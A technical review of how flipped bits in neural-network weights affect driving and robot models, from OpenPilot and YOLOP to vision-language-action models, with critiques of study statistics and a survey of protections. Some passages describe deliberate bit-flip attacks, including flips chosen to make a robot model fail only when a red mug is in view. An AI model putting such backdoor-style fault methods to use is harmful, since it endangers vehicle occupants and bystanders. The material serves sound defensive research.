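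The researchers used the random sample to show that their two-step method finds critical faults more effectively. For a second set of 1,692 faults, they simulated only those in the sensitive layers, and the rate of critical faults on the straight road rose from 0.21% to 0.24%. They count this as a 14% improvement, but it amounts to less than one extra fault. The real benefit was a 41% cut in computing time.

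### Emergency lane keeping

Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Impact of Soft Errors on AI-Based Perception in Automotive*, had tested only lane centring. The 2026 study added emergency lane keeping, which leaves the steering to the driver until the car comes within half a metre of the edge of its lane. In these tests the car travelled at 60 km/h and drifted right at 0.3 metres per second. The system therefore had about 1.7 seconds, or 28 metres of travel, to respond before the car reached the line.

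Two high-impact faults made the car leave its lane in daylight, and no low-impact fault did. In the example the researchers show, the system activated on time, but the faulty network gave it the wrong lane centre and the system could not bring the car back. They do not give the number of runs, so there is no failure rate to compare with lane centring at 12 km/h. They report similar behaviour in other conditions but give no counts for night or rain.

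Emergency lane keeping is a safety function, but here it used the same network as lane centring to decide when to act and how far to steer. If a car relied on one copy of YOLOP for both functions, a single corrupted weight could make it drift towards the edge of the lane and also disable the system meant to prevent that drift. A backup would need lane information from another source, such as a separate network with its own copy of the weights.

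### The same faults on a car computer

The last test replaced part of the simulation with real hardware, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. YOLOP ran on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, and the controller ran on a separate real-time machine. The simulator still provided the road, the car and the camera images. The network and the controller both updated ten times a second, whereas the network had updated twenty times a second in the earlier simulations.

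Hegde and colleagues tested five high-impact and five low-impact faults in daylight. The high-impact faults caused two lane changes both in simulation and on the hardware, and the low-impact faults caused none in either. Typical steering angles were larger on the hardware than in simulation, by 8% for the low-impact faults and 19% for the high-impact ones. These results are reassuring about the simulation, but the test covered only ten faults and did not include night or rain.

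The researchers still changed the weights with software, so the experiment also did not test real memory faults. The result shows that the same corrupted weight has a similar effect when the network runs on a car computer with realistic delays. The experiment did not measure how often radiation or a worn-out memory chip would corrupt a weight in this way, or whether the computer would detect the corruption first.

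## Choosing the bit and the moment in OpenPilot, 2026

Zhao and colleagues introduced the fault during the drive, at a moment when a mistake would be especially dangerous, whereas researchers in the 2024 tests and the lane-centring study corrupted a weight before the car set off. They also chose which bits to flip by measuring how far each flip moved OpenPilot's planned path. With both methods, the car left its lane in 76% of runs and followed the vehicle ahead too closely in 42%. The choice of bits accounts for most of this effect, and the timing added much less.

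### Bits that move the path

The search begins with the importance score from the 2024 study, which Zhao and colleagues used to pick the 100 highest-ranked weights in Supercombo. That score estimates how much a weight matters for the accuracy of the path, but not whether a fault in it would make the car speed up or swerve. To find out, the researchers flipped one candidate bit at a time, ran the network on recorded driving footage and compared the new path with the original:

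score = path value with the flip − path value without it

The path value depends on the target failure. For unintended acceleration, it is how far ahead the path reaches, and for steering, it is the path's sideways position. If the original path reached 40 metres ahead and a flip extended it to 55 metres, that bit would score 15 for acceleration. For a combined failure, such as accelerating while steering left, the score is the sum of the forward and sideways changes.

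They kept the flip with the highest score, then searched again for a second. Flips in the fraction bits rarely scored well, so they searched only the upper 16 bits of each weight, which are the sign, the exponent and the top seven fraction bits. That leaves 1,600 candidate bits, so finding two flips takes about 3,200 trials, whereas testing every pair would take 1.28 million. This search can miss a pair of bits that do little damage separately but a lot together.

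Measuring each bit's effect also avoids assuming that corrupting a higher bit always does more harm. Kastner Research Group's *PrioriFI @ ASPLOS’26* (2026), which introduces a tool for finding a network's most sensitive bits, reports many exceptions.

### Waiting for a dangerous moment

The timing rules come from a line of work that began with the 2018 OpenPilot study by Rubaiyat and colleagues. An acceleration fault starts when the car is approaching the vehicle ahead and the time gap between them is below a limit, for example 2.5 seconds. Each run began with the car 50 metres behind another vehicle at 35 miles per hour, a gap of 3.2 seconds. At that speed, with a 2.5-second limit, the fault would start at a distance of about 39 metres.

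A fault that steers the car left starts when the car is close to the left edge of its lane and above a minimum speed, and the rule for steering right mirrors this. Zhao and colleagues do not give the distance or minimum speed they used. An earlier study with the same rules, *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022), used a distance of 10 centimetres and a minimum speed between 20 and 35 miles per hour.

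For comparison, Zhao and colleagues also started faults at random times between 20 and 40 seconds into the run. They chose this period because the car was travelling fast and was closer to the vehicle ahead, so even the random faults began in a fairly dangerous part of the drive.

### Four traffic situations, 400 runs

The researchers ran OpenPilot 0.8.9 in CARLA in four situations. The car followed another vehicle around a curve, the vehicle ahead slowed to 20 miles per hour at a junction, an obstacle brought traffic to a full stop, or another vehicle cut in. Each run lasted up to 60 seconds and ended early if there was a collision.

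They tested five types of fault: acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration combined with steering to either side. They ran each type 20 times in each of the four situations, for a total of 400 runs. The table compares the results with those for other ways of choosing the bits. All the faults consisted of two flipped bits.

| How the bits were chosen | Start of fault | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Front collision | Side collision | Average time to hazard |
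|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Random weights, sign bits | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 13.9 s |
| Top 50 weights, sign bits | Random | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 17.7 s |
| Top 20 weights, sign bits | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Effect on the path | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% | 6.5 s |
| Random weights, sign bits | Context rule | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 6.4 s |
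| Top 50 weights, sign bits | Context rule | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10.7 s |
| Top 20 weights, sign bits | Context rule | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% | 6.6 s |
| Effect on the path | Context rule | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% | 3.64 s |

"Context" in this study means the traffic and the car's own speed and position. Zhao and colleagues did not vary the weather or the light, so the results cannot show whether these faults are worse in rain or at night. They conclude that the same fault can have very different outcomes depending on the driving state. This is plausible, but they averaged the results over all four traffic situations, so readers cannot check it by comparing, say, the full stop with the curve.

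### How much the timing added

For bits chosen by their effect on the path, the context rules raised the share of runs with a following-distance hazard from 31% to 42.25% and the share with a lane departure from 68% to 76%. Front collisions rose by only three percentage points and side collisions by two, and either change could easily be due to chance.

In Zhao and colleagues' figures, context timing did not change the rates of hazards and accidents for random weights or the top 50, and for the top 20 the rate of front collisions fell from 3% to 1.5%. These results contradict their statement that context timing consistently increased hazards and accidents for every way of choosing bits.

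The average time to hazard fell from 6.5 to 3.64 seconds partly because of the method. The context rules start the fault when the car is already near the vehicle ahead or the edge of its lane, so it has less distance to cover before the situation counts as a hazard.

Timing should also matter less for corrupted weights than for brief faults, because a corrupted weight that does no harm on an empty road is still there when the car catches up with slower traffic.

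Zhou and colleagues briefly corrupted the throttle, brake and steering commands, instead of the weights, in the same version of OpenPilot. In one set of acceleration tests, faults that started before about 24 seconds caused no hazard, even if they lasted 2.5 seconds. Later faults caused a hazard only if they lasted at least 1.5 seconds.

Across all of Zhou and colleagues' tests, faults timed by context caused hazards in 83.4% of runs, compared with 53.5% for faults that started at random times and lasted 2.5 seconds. But the context method also set how long each fault lasted and how strong it was. When they used random durations of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and the same fault strengths, starting at a dangerous moment led to hazards in 26.9% of runs, compared with 39.8% for a random start. Much of the method's advantage may therefore have come from longer faults. Its acceleration faults took five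 seconds on average to cause a hazard, twice as long as the longest random faults.

Context timing helps find bad outcomes with fewer simulations, and it is realistic for an attacker who can watch the traffic and flip bits at will. Accidental bit flips aren't timed to dangerous moments, so the hazard rates with random timing are closer to what accidental flips of the same bits would cause.

### Steering faults and acceleration faults

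The type of fault mattered more than the timing. The table shows the results with context timing, from 80 runs of each type.

| Intended effect of the fault | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Front collision | Side collision | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 60% | 32.5% | 43.75% | 0% | 4.68 s |
| Steer left | 33.75% | 85% | 12.5% | 85% | 2.17 s |
| Steer right | 15% | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 1.32 s |
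| Accelerate and steer left | 50% | 87.5% | 41.25% | 57.5% | 6.95 s |
| Accelerate and steer right | 52.5% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 3.52 s |

Steering faults caused hazards sooner and led to more collisions than acceleration faults. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the network's estimates of sideways position and direction are more vulnerable to bit flips. A simpler explanation is that the car may have less than a metre to spare within its lane but more than 30 metres to the vehicle ahead, so equally large sideways and forward errors in its path would cause a lane departure first.

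The road may also explain the difference between steering left and steering right. Zhou and colleagues found that corrupted commands to steer right caused more hazards than those to steer left, because the car started in a lane near the right-hand guardrail on a road that curved left. Zhao and colleagues do not describe the car's starting lane, so a similar layout could explain why steering right produced a lane departure in every run.

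The faults also had effects that the researchers had not selected them for. Acceleration faults made the car leave its lane in about a third of runs, and faults that steered the car left caused some front collisions.

A human driver might prevent some of these accidents. Zhou and colleagues simulated a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react. When the corrupted commands were strong enough for the driver to notice, the driver prevented the original hazard in 83% of acceleration runs, but braking caused a new hazard in 67% of runs, for example by stopping the car in the middle of a lane. The driver prevented none of the steering hazards, which arose after 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, steering-only faults also caused hazards in less than 2.5 seconds on average, so a driver would often react too late to stop them.

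OpenPilot normally has another layer of protection in its Panda interface, which connects the software to the car and checks that commands stay within set limits. Zhou and colleagues note that these checks do not operate when OpenPilot runs with CARLA. Zhao and colleagues used the same versions of both programs and do not mention adding the checks, so some of their faults might have less effect in a real car. But the checks would not stop every fault, because Zhou and colleagues kept their corrupted commands within the limits and still caused hazards in most runs.

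### Where the figure of 29.56 comes from

Zhao and colleagues report in their summary that their new method found 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative, which flipped the signs of the top 20 weights at random times. They calculated this ratio by adding the two hazard rates for each method and dividing one sum by the other. The rates were 42.25% and 76% for their method, which add up to 118.25, and 3% and 1% for the alternative, which add up to 4.

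The figure counts hazards in runs, not distinct faults, and a run with both hazards counts twice. Counting each run that ended in a collision only once gives a similar ratio of 28.5 (85.5% to 3%). But the denominator is so small that a slight change in it would change the ratio a lot. If the sign flips in the top 20 weights had also used context timing, their rates would add up to 2.5, and the ratio would be 47.

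By the same sums, little of the advantage came from timing. At random times, the hazard rates for bits chosen by their effect on the path added up to 99, about 25 times the total for the best alternative. Context timing multiplied the sum of 99 by only 1.19.

Even the factor of 25 may overstate the benefit of the search, because the search could choose exponent bits while all the alternatives flipped only sign bits. A fairer comparison would flip two bits at random from the same 1,600 candidates. If that caused nearly as many hazards as the search did, most of the advantage would come from allowing exponent flips rather than from measuring each flip's effect.

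### Perhaps only five faults

Zhao and colleagues do not state how many different pairs of bits they tested in the 400 runs. The search used recorded footage rather than the simulated traffic, so it should return the same pair each time for a given type of fault. With five types, there were probably about five pairs, each tested 80 times.

Repeated runs of the same fault in the same traffic situation may also have had nearly the same outcome. With the fault that combined acceleration and steering right, 75% of runs ended in a side collision and 25% in a front collision. That split would result if all 20 runs in each of three traffic situations ended in a side collision and all 20 in the fourth ended in a front collision. The published results do not show whether this happened, but if it did, the 80 runs provided little more information than four would have.

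This makes the size of the timing effect uncertain. If every run were independent, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the rises in following-distance hazards (p ≈ 0.001) and lane departures (p ≈ 0.01). But the first rise is 45 runs, only slightly more than the number of runs in two of the 20 combinations of fault and traffic situation. A different set of five pairs could give a noticeably larger or smaller effect.

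Five deliberately chosen pairs also give almost no information about the danger of a random fault. Supercombo's 186 million bits form about 1.7 × 10^16 pairs when the two flips can be in different weights. Zhao and colleagues give a total of 53 billion and cite the 2024 study, but that study's published figure for Supercombo is 5.8 billion, which includes only pairs within one weight. The search was designed to find some of the worst pairs, so the 76% rate of lane departures is not an estimate for the rest, whichever total one uses.

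The runs with random weights do not fill this gap, because they left out exponent flips. The 2.6% hazard rate that Schmedding and colleagues measured with random faults in OpenPilot is still the more relevant figure for an accidental double flip in one weight. The worst pairs matter more for security, since an attacker who can choose the bits needs only one pair that works.

### Why high-ranked weights looked harmless this time

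The two OpenPilot studies seem to conflict on the 50 highest-ranked weights. Faults in these weights often caused hazards in the 2024 study, but in the 2026 study the results were the same as without a fault.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits flipped | Any two bits of one weight | The sign bits of two weights |
| Start of fault | Before the drive | During the drive |
| Too close to vehicle ahead | 7.9% | 0% |
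| Left the lane | 16.3% | 1%, as without a fault |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that ranking weights by importance does not identify those that matter for safety. The choice of bits is a more likely reason for the difference. Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.05 gives −0.05, a change of only 0.1. Flipping any of three exponent bits would make the weight larger. The lowest doubles it, another multiplies it by 16, to 0.8, and the top one multiplies it by 2^128. Two randomly chosen bits of this weight include at least one of those three about 18% of the time. That is close to the 22.7% of runs with a hazard in 2024, but the match may be a coincidence because the 50 weights have different values.

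Flipping any of the remaining exponent bits would shrink the weight, in most cases almost to zero. That changes it by only about 0.05, half as much as flipping the sign. If sign flips in these weights are harmless, most flips that shrink them probably are too, and the main danger would be flips that enlarge them.

The later start may also have hidden some hazards. In the 2024 study, hazards from high-ranked weights took at least 15 seconds to appear, and a fault that starts 40 seconds into a 60-second run leaves only 20 seconds for one to appear. The studies also used different roads and traffic, so the bits are not the only difference between them.

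The 2026 search gives some support to the ranking, because it found its damaging bits within the 100 highest-ranked weights. But Zhao and colleagues did not run the same search on 100 random weights, so it is still unclear whether the ranking helped. Flipping sign bits and exponent bits separately in the same 50 weights, with the same traffic and starting time, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the type of bit flipped.

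### A newer version with 16-bit weights

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on OpenPilot 0.10.3, which stores its weights in the 16-bit format, so the most extreme errors are much smaller. The network is different too. *openpilot 0.10*, the release notes from OpenPilot's developer comma.ai, reports that the 0.10 series introduced an entirely new way of training it. The notes for the tested version, *openpilot 0.10.3*, also describe a change to the layer that combines information over time.

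The researchers used only the curve and the junction, and searched only for bits that cause acceleration. The percentages are based on 40 runs, 20 in each situation.

| OpenPilot 0.10.3 | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Front collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 50 weights | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect on the path | 35% | 50% | 27.5% | 0% |

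Two flipped bits could still cause a collision, so smaller numbers did not remove the problem. But these runs probably all used the same pair of bits, so they are not enough to determine whether the new version is more or less sensitive to faults than the old one. The 2.5% for the top 50 weights comes from a single run.

It is also unclear how the fault made the car follow too closely. The 0.10 release notes describe the network's direct control of the car's speed as an experimental feature, and Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they turned it on. If it was off, the forward part of the planned path may not have set the speed, and the fault could instead have distorted the network's estimate of where the vehicle ahead was.

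comma.ai has since released another version with a newly trained network. Its notes, *openpilot 0.11*, state that the driving models in earlier releases did not reliably keep to reasonable speeds on motorways. Anyone testing acceleration faults in those releases at higher speeds would need plenty of fault-free runs to separate the effect of the flipped bits from the network's ordinary speed errors.

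## Weight faults in vision-language-action models

OpenPilot's Supercombo has fewer than six million weights, while Alpamayo 1.5, a research driving model from NVIDIA, has about 11 billion. Alpamayo 1.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), like the Alpamayo R1 model tested in fog and darkness. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of weight faults in a driving VLA. The driving tests in *FaultGene* (2026) flip bits in processor registers, which hold the values in a running calculation, rather than in stored weights.

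The closest evidence comes from robot arms. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that hundreds of random bit flips did little harm to robot models with 8-bit weights. Deliberately chosen flips stopped the same models from completing tasks, and the number needed ranged from one to about 300.

### From images to a path

The larger part of a VLA, called the backbone, processes the camera images and any text. An action head then turns the backbone's internal values into movements. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5, whose backbone first writes a short explanation of what the car should do. Its action head is a separate network, called the action expert, that reads values from every layer of the backbone and outputs accelerations and curvatures. Conventional software converts these into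 a path.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) notes that the original Alpamayo has no separate interface between its reasoning and action parts. Engineers therefore cannot check a readable quantity there, such as the distance to the car ahead.

A constant curvature error of 0.002 per metre shifts the planned path sideways by 0.9 metres after 30 metres and 3.6 metres after 60. The model replans before the car gets that far, but a corrupted weight could bend every new path the same way.

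Larger models also have more memory exposed to faults. Alpamayo 1.5's weights take up 22 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 950 times as much memory as Supercombo's at four bytes each. If faults are spread evenly over memory, about 950 times as many would affect Alpamayo 1.5's weights. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes an even larger model, with 32 billion weights in the backbone and 2.3 billion in the action expert, but NVIDIA tested it on a data-centre processor.

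### Three ways to produce an action

With **direct regression**, the network calculates the numbers for a movement in one pass, so an error in the last layer directly changes the movement.

With **action tokens**, the network chooses each number from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses its next word. A list of 256 values between −1 and 1 has steps of about 0.008. A small error has no effect if the same value still gets the highest score, but the movement can change abruptly if another value scores higher.

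With **flow matching**, the network starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement. Alpamayo 1.5 does this in ten steps:

new value = old value + estimated change ÷ 10

If the random starting value is 0.9 and the correct action is 0.2, the estimated change should be −0.7 at every step. The network uses the same weights at each step, so a corrupted weight can affect all ten.

Speed is one reason to use flow matching in a car. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), producing a path took 8.75 milliseconds with five flow-matching steps and 222 milliseconds with tokens.

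### Robot tests with 8-bit weights

Gao and colleagues tested two versions of OpenVLA, a robot model with seven billion weights. One uses direct regression and the other uses action tokens. They also tested π0 and π0.5, which have about 3.3 billion weights and use flow matching. Most tests were closed-loop simulations from LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks, with 30 to 50 runs per result.

The researchers stored the weights as 8-bit integers, with one scaling factor for each row of weights. If the largest weight in a row is 0.254, the factor is 0.002, and a weight of 0.01 is stored as 5. Flipping the top bit changes the 5 to −123, which represents a weight of −0.246. A flip can therefore make a small weight about as large in magnitude as the largest in its row, but not much larger. They flipped at most one bit per weight and left the scaling factors, a known weak point, intact. They also assumed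 that the computer had no effective ECC.

| Model and tasks | Action head | Success without faults | Selected flips and result | Success with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | Tokens | 88% | 3 flips: 0% | 80% (300 flips) |
| OpenVLA, Object | Tokens | 80% | 5 flips: 0% | – |
| OpenVLA, Goal | Tokens | 83% | 2 flips: 0% | – |
| OpenVLA, Long | Tokens | 50% | 1 flip: 0% | – |
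| π0, Spatial | Flow matching | 70% | About 100 flips: 0% | About 70% (300 flips) |
| π0, Object | Flow matching | 87% | 100 flips: 3% | 70% (100 flips) |
| π0.5, Spatial | Flow matching | 93% | 300 flips: 0% | 97% (300 flips) |

The evidence on direct regression is thinner. Gao and colleagues state that one selected flip made the direct-regression version of OpenVLA fail, but they give no success counts. In open-loop tests, three selected flips changed its movements by about the size of a typical movement, while 300 random flips changed them by about 0.5% of that.

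Token models can also need more than five flips to fail completely. In a second simulator, one such model still succeeded in 4% of runs on one task after five flips, and its success rate reached zero only after ten.

Random flips were mostly harmless, but many dangerous bits could still exist. Gao and colleagues repeated the test of 300 random flips on OpenVLA with five random seeds, and success averaged 90%. If each repeat used different flips, 1,500 flips caused no collapse, so probably no more than one flip in 500 would cause one by itself. The model has more than 50 billion weight bits, so 100 million of them could still be dangerous.

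The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without faults, 16 of 20 with 100 random bit flips and none of 20 with 100 selected flips. They flipped the bits in software, so the test did not include physical memory faults. The comparison was uneven because 99 of the selected flips were in the output layer and 96 changed the top bit, while the random flips were spread over the model and all eight bit positions. Random top-bit flips in the output layer might also have made the robot fail.

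### Where the damaging bits were

In both versions of OpenVLA, the search selected flips mostly in an early layer of the language model, and in the direct-regression version also in the action head. In π0, it selected flips mostly in the last layer of the action expert. Protecting about 3% of the weights made the token model much harder to break, but a similar approach failed on π0. There may be other harmful bits that the search did not find.

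Kim and colleagues found a similar concentration in Alpamayo 1.5, although they were removing parts of the network to make it smaller, not injecting faults. In one type of layer in the action expert, 10% of the units accounted for about 98% of the estimated importance. Keeping only the most important 6% of units in these layers changed the average path error by no more than a centimetre, while keeping the same number of randomly chosen units raised it from 0.95 to 3.47 metres.

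Most weights in those layers therefore matter little if removed, but, as with LBC, a bit flip that greatly enlarges one of them could still do damage.

### Why the action head might matter

Flow matching may correct some errors. In the example with a correct action of 0.2, suppose a fault adds 0.1 to the estimated change at every step. If the network otherwise repeats the same estimate, the final action is 0.3. If it instead re-estimates the change needed to reach 0.2 from each new position, it corrects all but the last step's error, and the final action is 0.21. If the fault shifts the network's target to 0.3, the extra steps don't help.

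Gao and colleagues found some evidence of such correction. When they changed the random starting numbers, the final movement changed by only 16–38% as much as the numbers did in π0 and 4–22% as much in π0.5. However, individual flips moved π0.5's output more than π0's in open-loop tests, even though π0.5 needed more flips to fail completely. The researchers say these tests do not establish why the flow-matching models needed more flips.

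The number of flips also depends on how good the search is. A different search needed about 1,000 flips to stop π0, ten times as many, so a better search than either might need far fewer than 100. The models differ in size, training and layout as well as in their action heads. *A1* (2026) describes a robot model that can use either flow matching or direct regression with the same type of backbone. Testing faults in both versions would be a fairer comparison of the action heads.

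### Sixteen-bit weights are more fragile

The reassuring results for random flips apply to 8-bit weights, but NVIDIA distributes Alpamayo 2 Super in a 16-bit format called BF16. Unlike the 16-bit format in the earlier table of bit flips, BF16 has eight exponent bits, as many as the 32-bit format, so flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2^128, as it does in the 32-bit format.

Ten or more random bit flips in BF16 weights made the direct-regression version of OpenVLA produce invalid numbers. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that tested OpenPilot) reports that 68 random flips reduced the same type of model's success rate from about 98% to zero. One of the 16 bits in each BF16 weight is the top exponent bit, so 68 random flips have about a 99% chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit. Invalid numbers are easy to detect, and a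 car could reject them before they reach the steering.

Compressing a driving model may not remove this weakness. *FlashDrive* (2026) reduces the weights in Alpamayo 1.5's backbone to four bits but keeps the action expert in BF16, because its output is the most sensitive to numerical errors. Figures from Kim and colleagues imply that one type of layer in the expert holds about 1.8 billion weights. Even if every other weight in the model used four bits, those layers would take up more than 40% of the memory for weights. A random bit flip would therefore often hit a part of the model that is sensitive and stored in the more fragile format.

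### Faults in the language backbone

A fault in the backbone can affect the explanation, the path or both. Soft errors are bit flips that do not damage the hardware. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of language models that solved mathematics problems or wrote code. At low error rates, the wrong answers were mostly fluent but illogical. At higher rates, the models solving mathematics problems also mixed languages or stopped too early, and eventually they produced nonsense.

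Fluent but wrong reasoning would be the hardest kind of error to notice in a car. But some of the illogical answers may not have been caused by the faults. The lowest error rate was one flip per trillion bits, and a model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so about nine in ten tests at that rate would contain no flip. Wen and colleagues do not report what kinds of mistakes the models made without faults, so readers cannot subtract those mistakes from the results.

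The attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, and the fully connected layers were the most sensitive. The table that converts word fragments into numbers was the least sensitive. This is partly because the fully connected layers typically hold more than 60% of the weights, so they receive more flips at the same error rate. The model also reads only the table entries for the word fragments in its input, so flips in the other entries have no effect.

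The explanation and the path can also fail separately, so a plausible explanation is not enough to show that the path is sound. When Kim and colleagues removed parts of Alpamayo's backbone and tried to preserve only the explanations, the model could still produce similar text, but its path error rose from 0.84 to 1.58 metres.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, injected errors into the calculations, not the weights, of a system that plays Minecraft. The language model that planned the tasks began to fail at about two errors per 100 million bits, while the smaller network that controlled each movement tolerated about 5,000 times as many. One reason is that the system plans only occasionally, so a bad plan lasts for many steps, while the controller can soon correct itself. A corrupted weight would remove much of the controller's advantage.

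### From robot tasks to traffic

The robot results are most relevant to driving models with 8-bit weights and similar action heads. Closed-loop failure should also carry over to driving models. Gao and colleagues argue that three bit flips stopped OpenVLA completely because small errors build up over about 200 steps. But the average change was 0.105, about 62% of the size of the model's typical movement, so the errors were not especially small. The longest tasks failed after a single flip, which fits their explanation, but the model completed only half of those tasks even without a fault.

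The number of flips that reduces a robot's task success to zero cannot be used to estimate how many would cause a traffic hazard. A robot that freezes has failed its task, but slowing to a stop may be safe for a car, depending on where it stops. A robot arm can swing wide and still finish its task, but a car that swings wide by a metre may enter the next lane.

Open-loop tests of a driving VLA would not settle this either. Kim and colleagues tested a compressed version of Alpamayo that had a higher open-loop path error than the original (1.24 metres, up from 0.84) but left the road in fewer closed-loop runs (4.7%, compared with 7%). On a set of harder scenes, the original left the road in 26.5% of runs, so a fault test on those scenes would need many fault-free runs to show how much the fault added.

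Gao and colleagues did not combine faults with different weather or lighting. Fog and darkness change Alpamayo's paths even without a fault, but nobody has measured whether they make a corrupted weight more harmful.

*FlipVLA* shows that the effect of a fixed set of flips can depend almost entirely on the scene. The researchers chose 68 flips to make a robot model fail only when a red mug was in view. Success fell from 97% to 10% with the mug but stayed at 98% without any added objects. A flow-matching model behaved similarly. Success also fell with orange mugs, to between 65% and 83%, probably because they look similar to red ones. The researchers designed these faults to depend on the scene, so the results do not show how often accidental flips would do so. But a test without added objects would have missed the fault, and a driving test in clear daylight could likewise miss a fault that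 matters only at night.

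## Protections, and whether they hold in other conditions

Engineers can repair a corrupted weight before the network uses it, limit the extreme values it causes inside the network, or reject the path it leads to. A check on the stored weights works as well in fog as in sunshine, because the correct weights never change during a drive. The other two protections depend on which values and paths count as normal, and that can change with the weather.

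### Checking, copying and reloading weights

A checksum is a short number calculated from a block of data. The driving software can calculate one for each block of weights when it starts, recalculate it during the drive, and reload any block whose checksum has changed. A simple sum can miss two bit flips that cancel out, such as a 0 becoming a 1 in one weight and a 1 becoming a 0 at the same position in another, so a stronger formula is safer. If the memory cell itself is defective, the software also has to load the block into a different part of memory.

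The main overhead of checksums is rereading all the weights. If the computer can devote one gigabyte per second to this, a full pass takes about 0.02 seconds for Supercombo, 0.09 seconds for LBC and 22 seconds for Alpamayo 1.5. LBC's hazards typically appeared after one to two seconds, so continuous checking could catch a fault before it causes a hazard. A 22-second pass could be too slow for a model that fails that quickly. None of the driving experiments tested checksums, so these are estimates.

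Some methods correct corrupted weights without reloading a clean copy. *Aspis* (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues, 2024) mentions RADAR, which uses checksums, and MILR, which calculates the correct values from the mathematical relationship between a layer's inputs, outputs and weights.

Running the whole network twice and comparing the results catches errors in the calculation. It does not catch a corrupted weight if both runs read it from the same memory, because both results will be wrong in the same way. Catching that requires a separate copy of the weights for each run. Two copies are enough to detect an error, and a third lets the computer go with the majority.

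Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, put the overhead of triplication at 200%. In their example, a car must process an image every 33 milliseconds and its object detector takes 25.5, so any protection that runs on the same processor must add less than 30% to the detector's running time. In their comparison, which covers brief calculation errors rather than corrupted weights, duplicating only the most vulnerable calculations adds about 30% and catches roughly 60% of harmful errors.

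### Guarding only the most sensitive weights

Full protection also takes up memory. Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would add about 0.9 gigabytes to a model with seven billion 8-bit weights. Protecting 3.1% of those weights in the same way would take about 27 megabytes.

*Aspis* is a software tool for this kind of selective protection. It ranks weights by the importance score used in the 2024 driving tests and stores redundant data to correct errors in the highest-ranked ones. Developers who use it can trade speed against reliability. It is designed to keep the network running after a double flip. Its creators report that it makes networks more resilient than earlier methods do.

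Protecting only a short list of weights does little against accidental faults, however. By the earlier estimate for LBC, protecting the 500 highest-ranked weights would prevent only about one in 20,000 hazardous double flips. It would do more against an attacker who looks for the most damaging bits.

Gao and colleagues tested that case on the version of OpenVLA that uses action tokens. They treated the weights in one early layer of the language model as perfectly protected and searched elsewhere for the most damaging bits. Each result in the table comes from 30 simulated robot runs. Without faults, the model succeeded in 90% of runs.

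| Protected weights | Share of all weights | Success after 3 flips | After 10 flips | After 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| One early layer | 3.1% | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Random selection | 3.0% | 10% | – | – |

The 60% success rate comes from 18 successes in 30 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 41% to 77%. A 60% rate is a large improvement on total failure after three flips, but a car that failed in four of ten drives would still be unusable.

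In the direct-regression version of OpenVLA, protecting only the action head hardly helped, because the search found equally damaging bits in the early layer. With both protected (5.3% of the weights), it took 100 bit flips instead of three to cause a large open-loop error. The approach failed on the flow-matching model π0, where the search still found damaging bits with 14% of the action expert protected.

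A list made in one driving condition may miss weights that are important in another, because the importance score depends on the images used to calculate it. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.0001 in daylight and 0.02 at night. The score uses the square of the gradient, so it is 40,000 times higher at night, and a list based on daylight images would probably leave this weight out.

No published driving test has compared such lists, but Hegde and colleagues found that the most sensitive layers differed between a straight road and a winding one. Engineers could make a list for each condition and protect every weight on any of the lists. If two lists of 500 weights had 300 in common, the combined list would have 700, still only 0.003% of LBC's weights. Protecting whole layers, as Gao and colleagues did, is also less likely to miss a weight that matters only at night.

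### Clipping extreme values

Range restriction leaves the corrupted weight in place but limits the values it produces. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman developed the best-known version, Ranger. They ran networks without faults on about 20% of their training data and recorded the smallest and largest outputs of each activation layer, which applies a function such as replacing negative values with 0. When the network is in use, Ranger replaces any value outside these bounds with the nearest bound. This adds about 0.5% to the number of calculations.

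In the earlier example, a unit with a correct output of 0.4 produced 3.4 × 10^37 after its weight's top exponent bit flipped. If the largest output in the fault-free runs was 6, Ranger replaces this value with 6. A unit in the next layer that multiplies it by 0.01 then receives 0.06 instead of 0.004, a small error that its other inputs may outweigh. If the flip had only changed the weight from 0.5 to 0.75, the output would have been 0.45, which Ranger would have left unchanged because it is within the bounds.

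Chen, Li and Pattabiraman tested Ranger on two networks that steer from camera images. Ranger reduced the share of faults that caused a large steering error from 25% to 0.5% in a model from comma.ai, and from 20% to 7% in NVIDIA's Dave. But they flipped bits in the results of calculations and assumed that ECC protected the weights.

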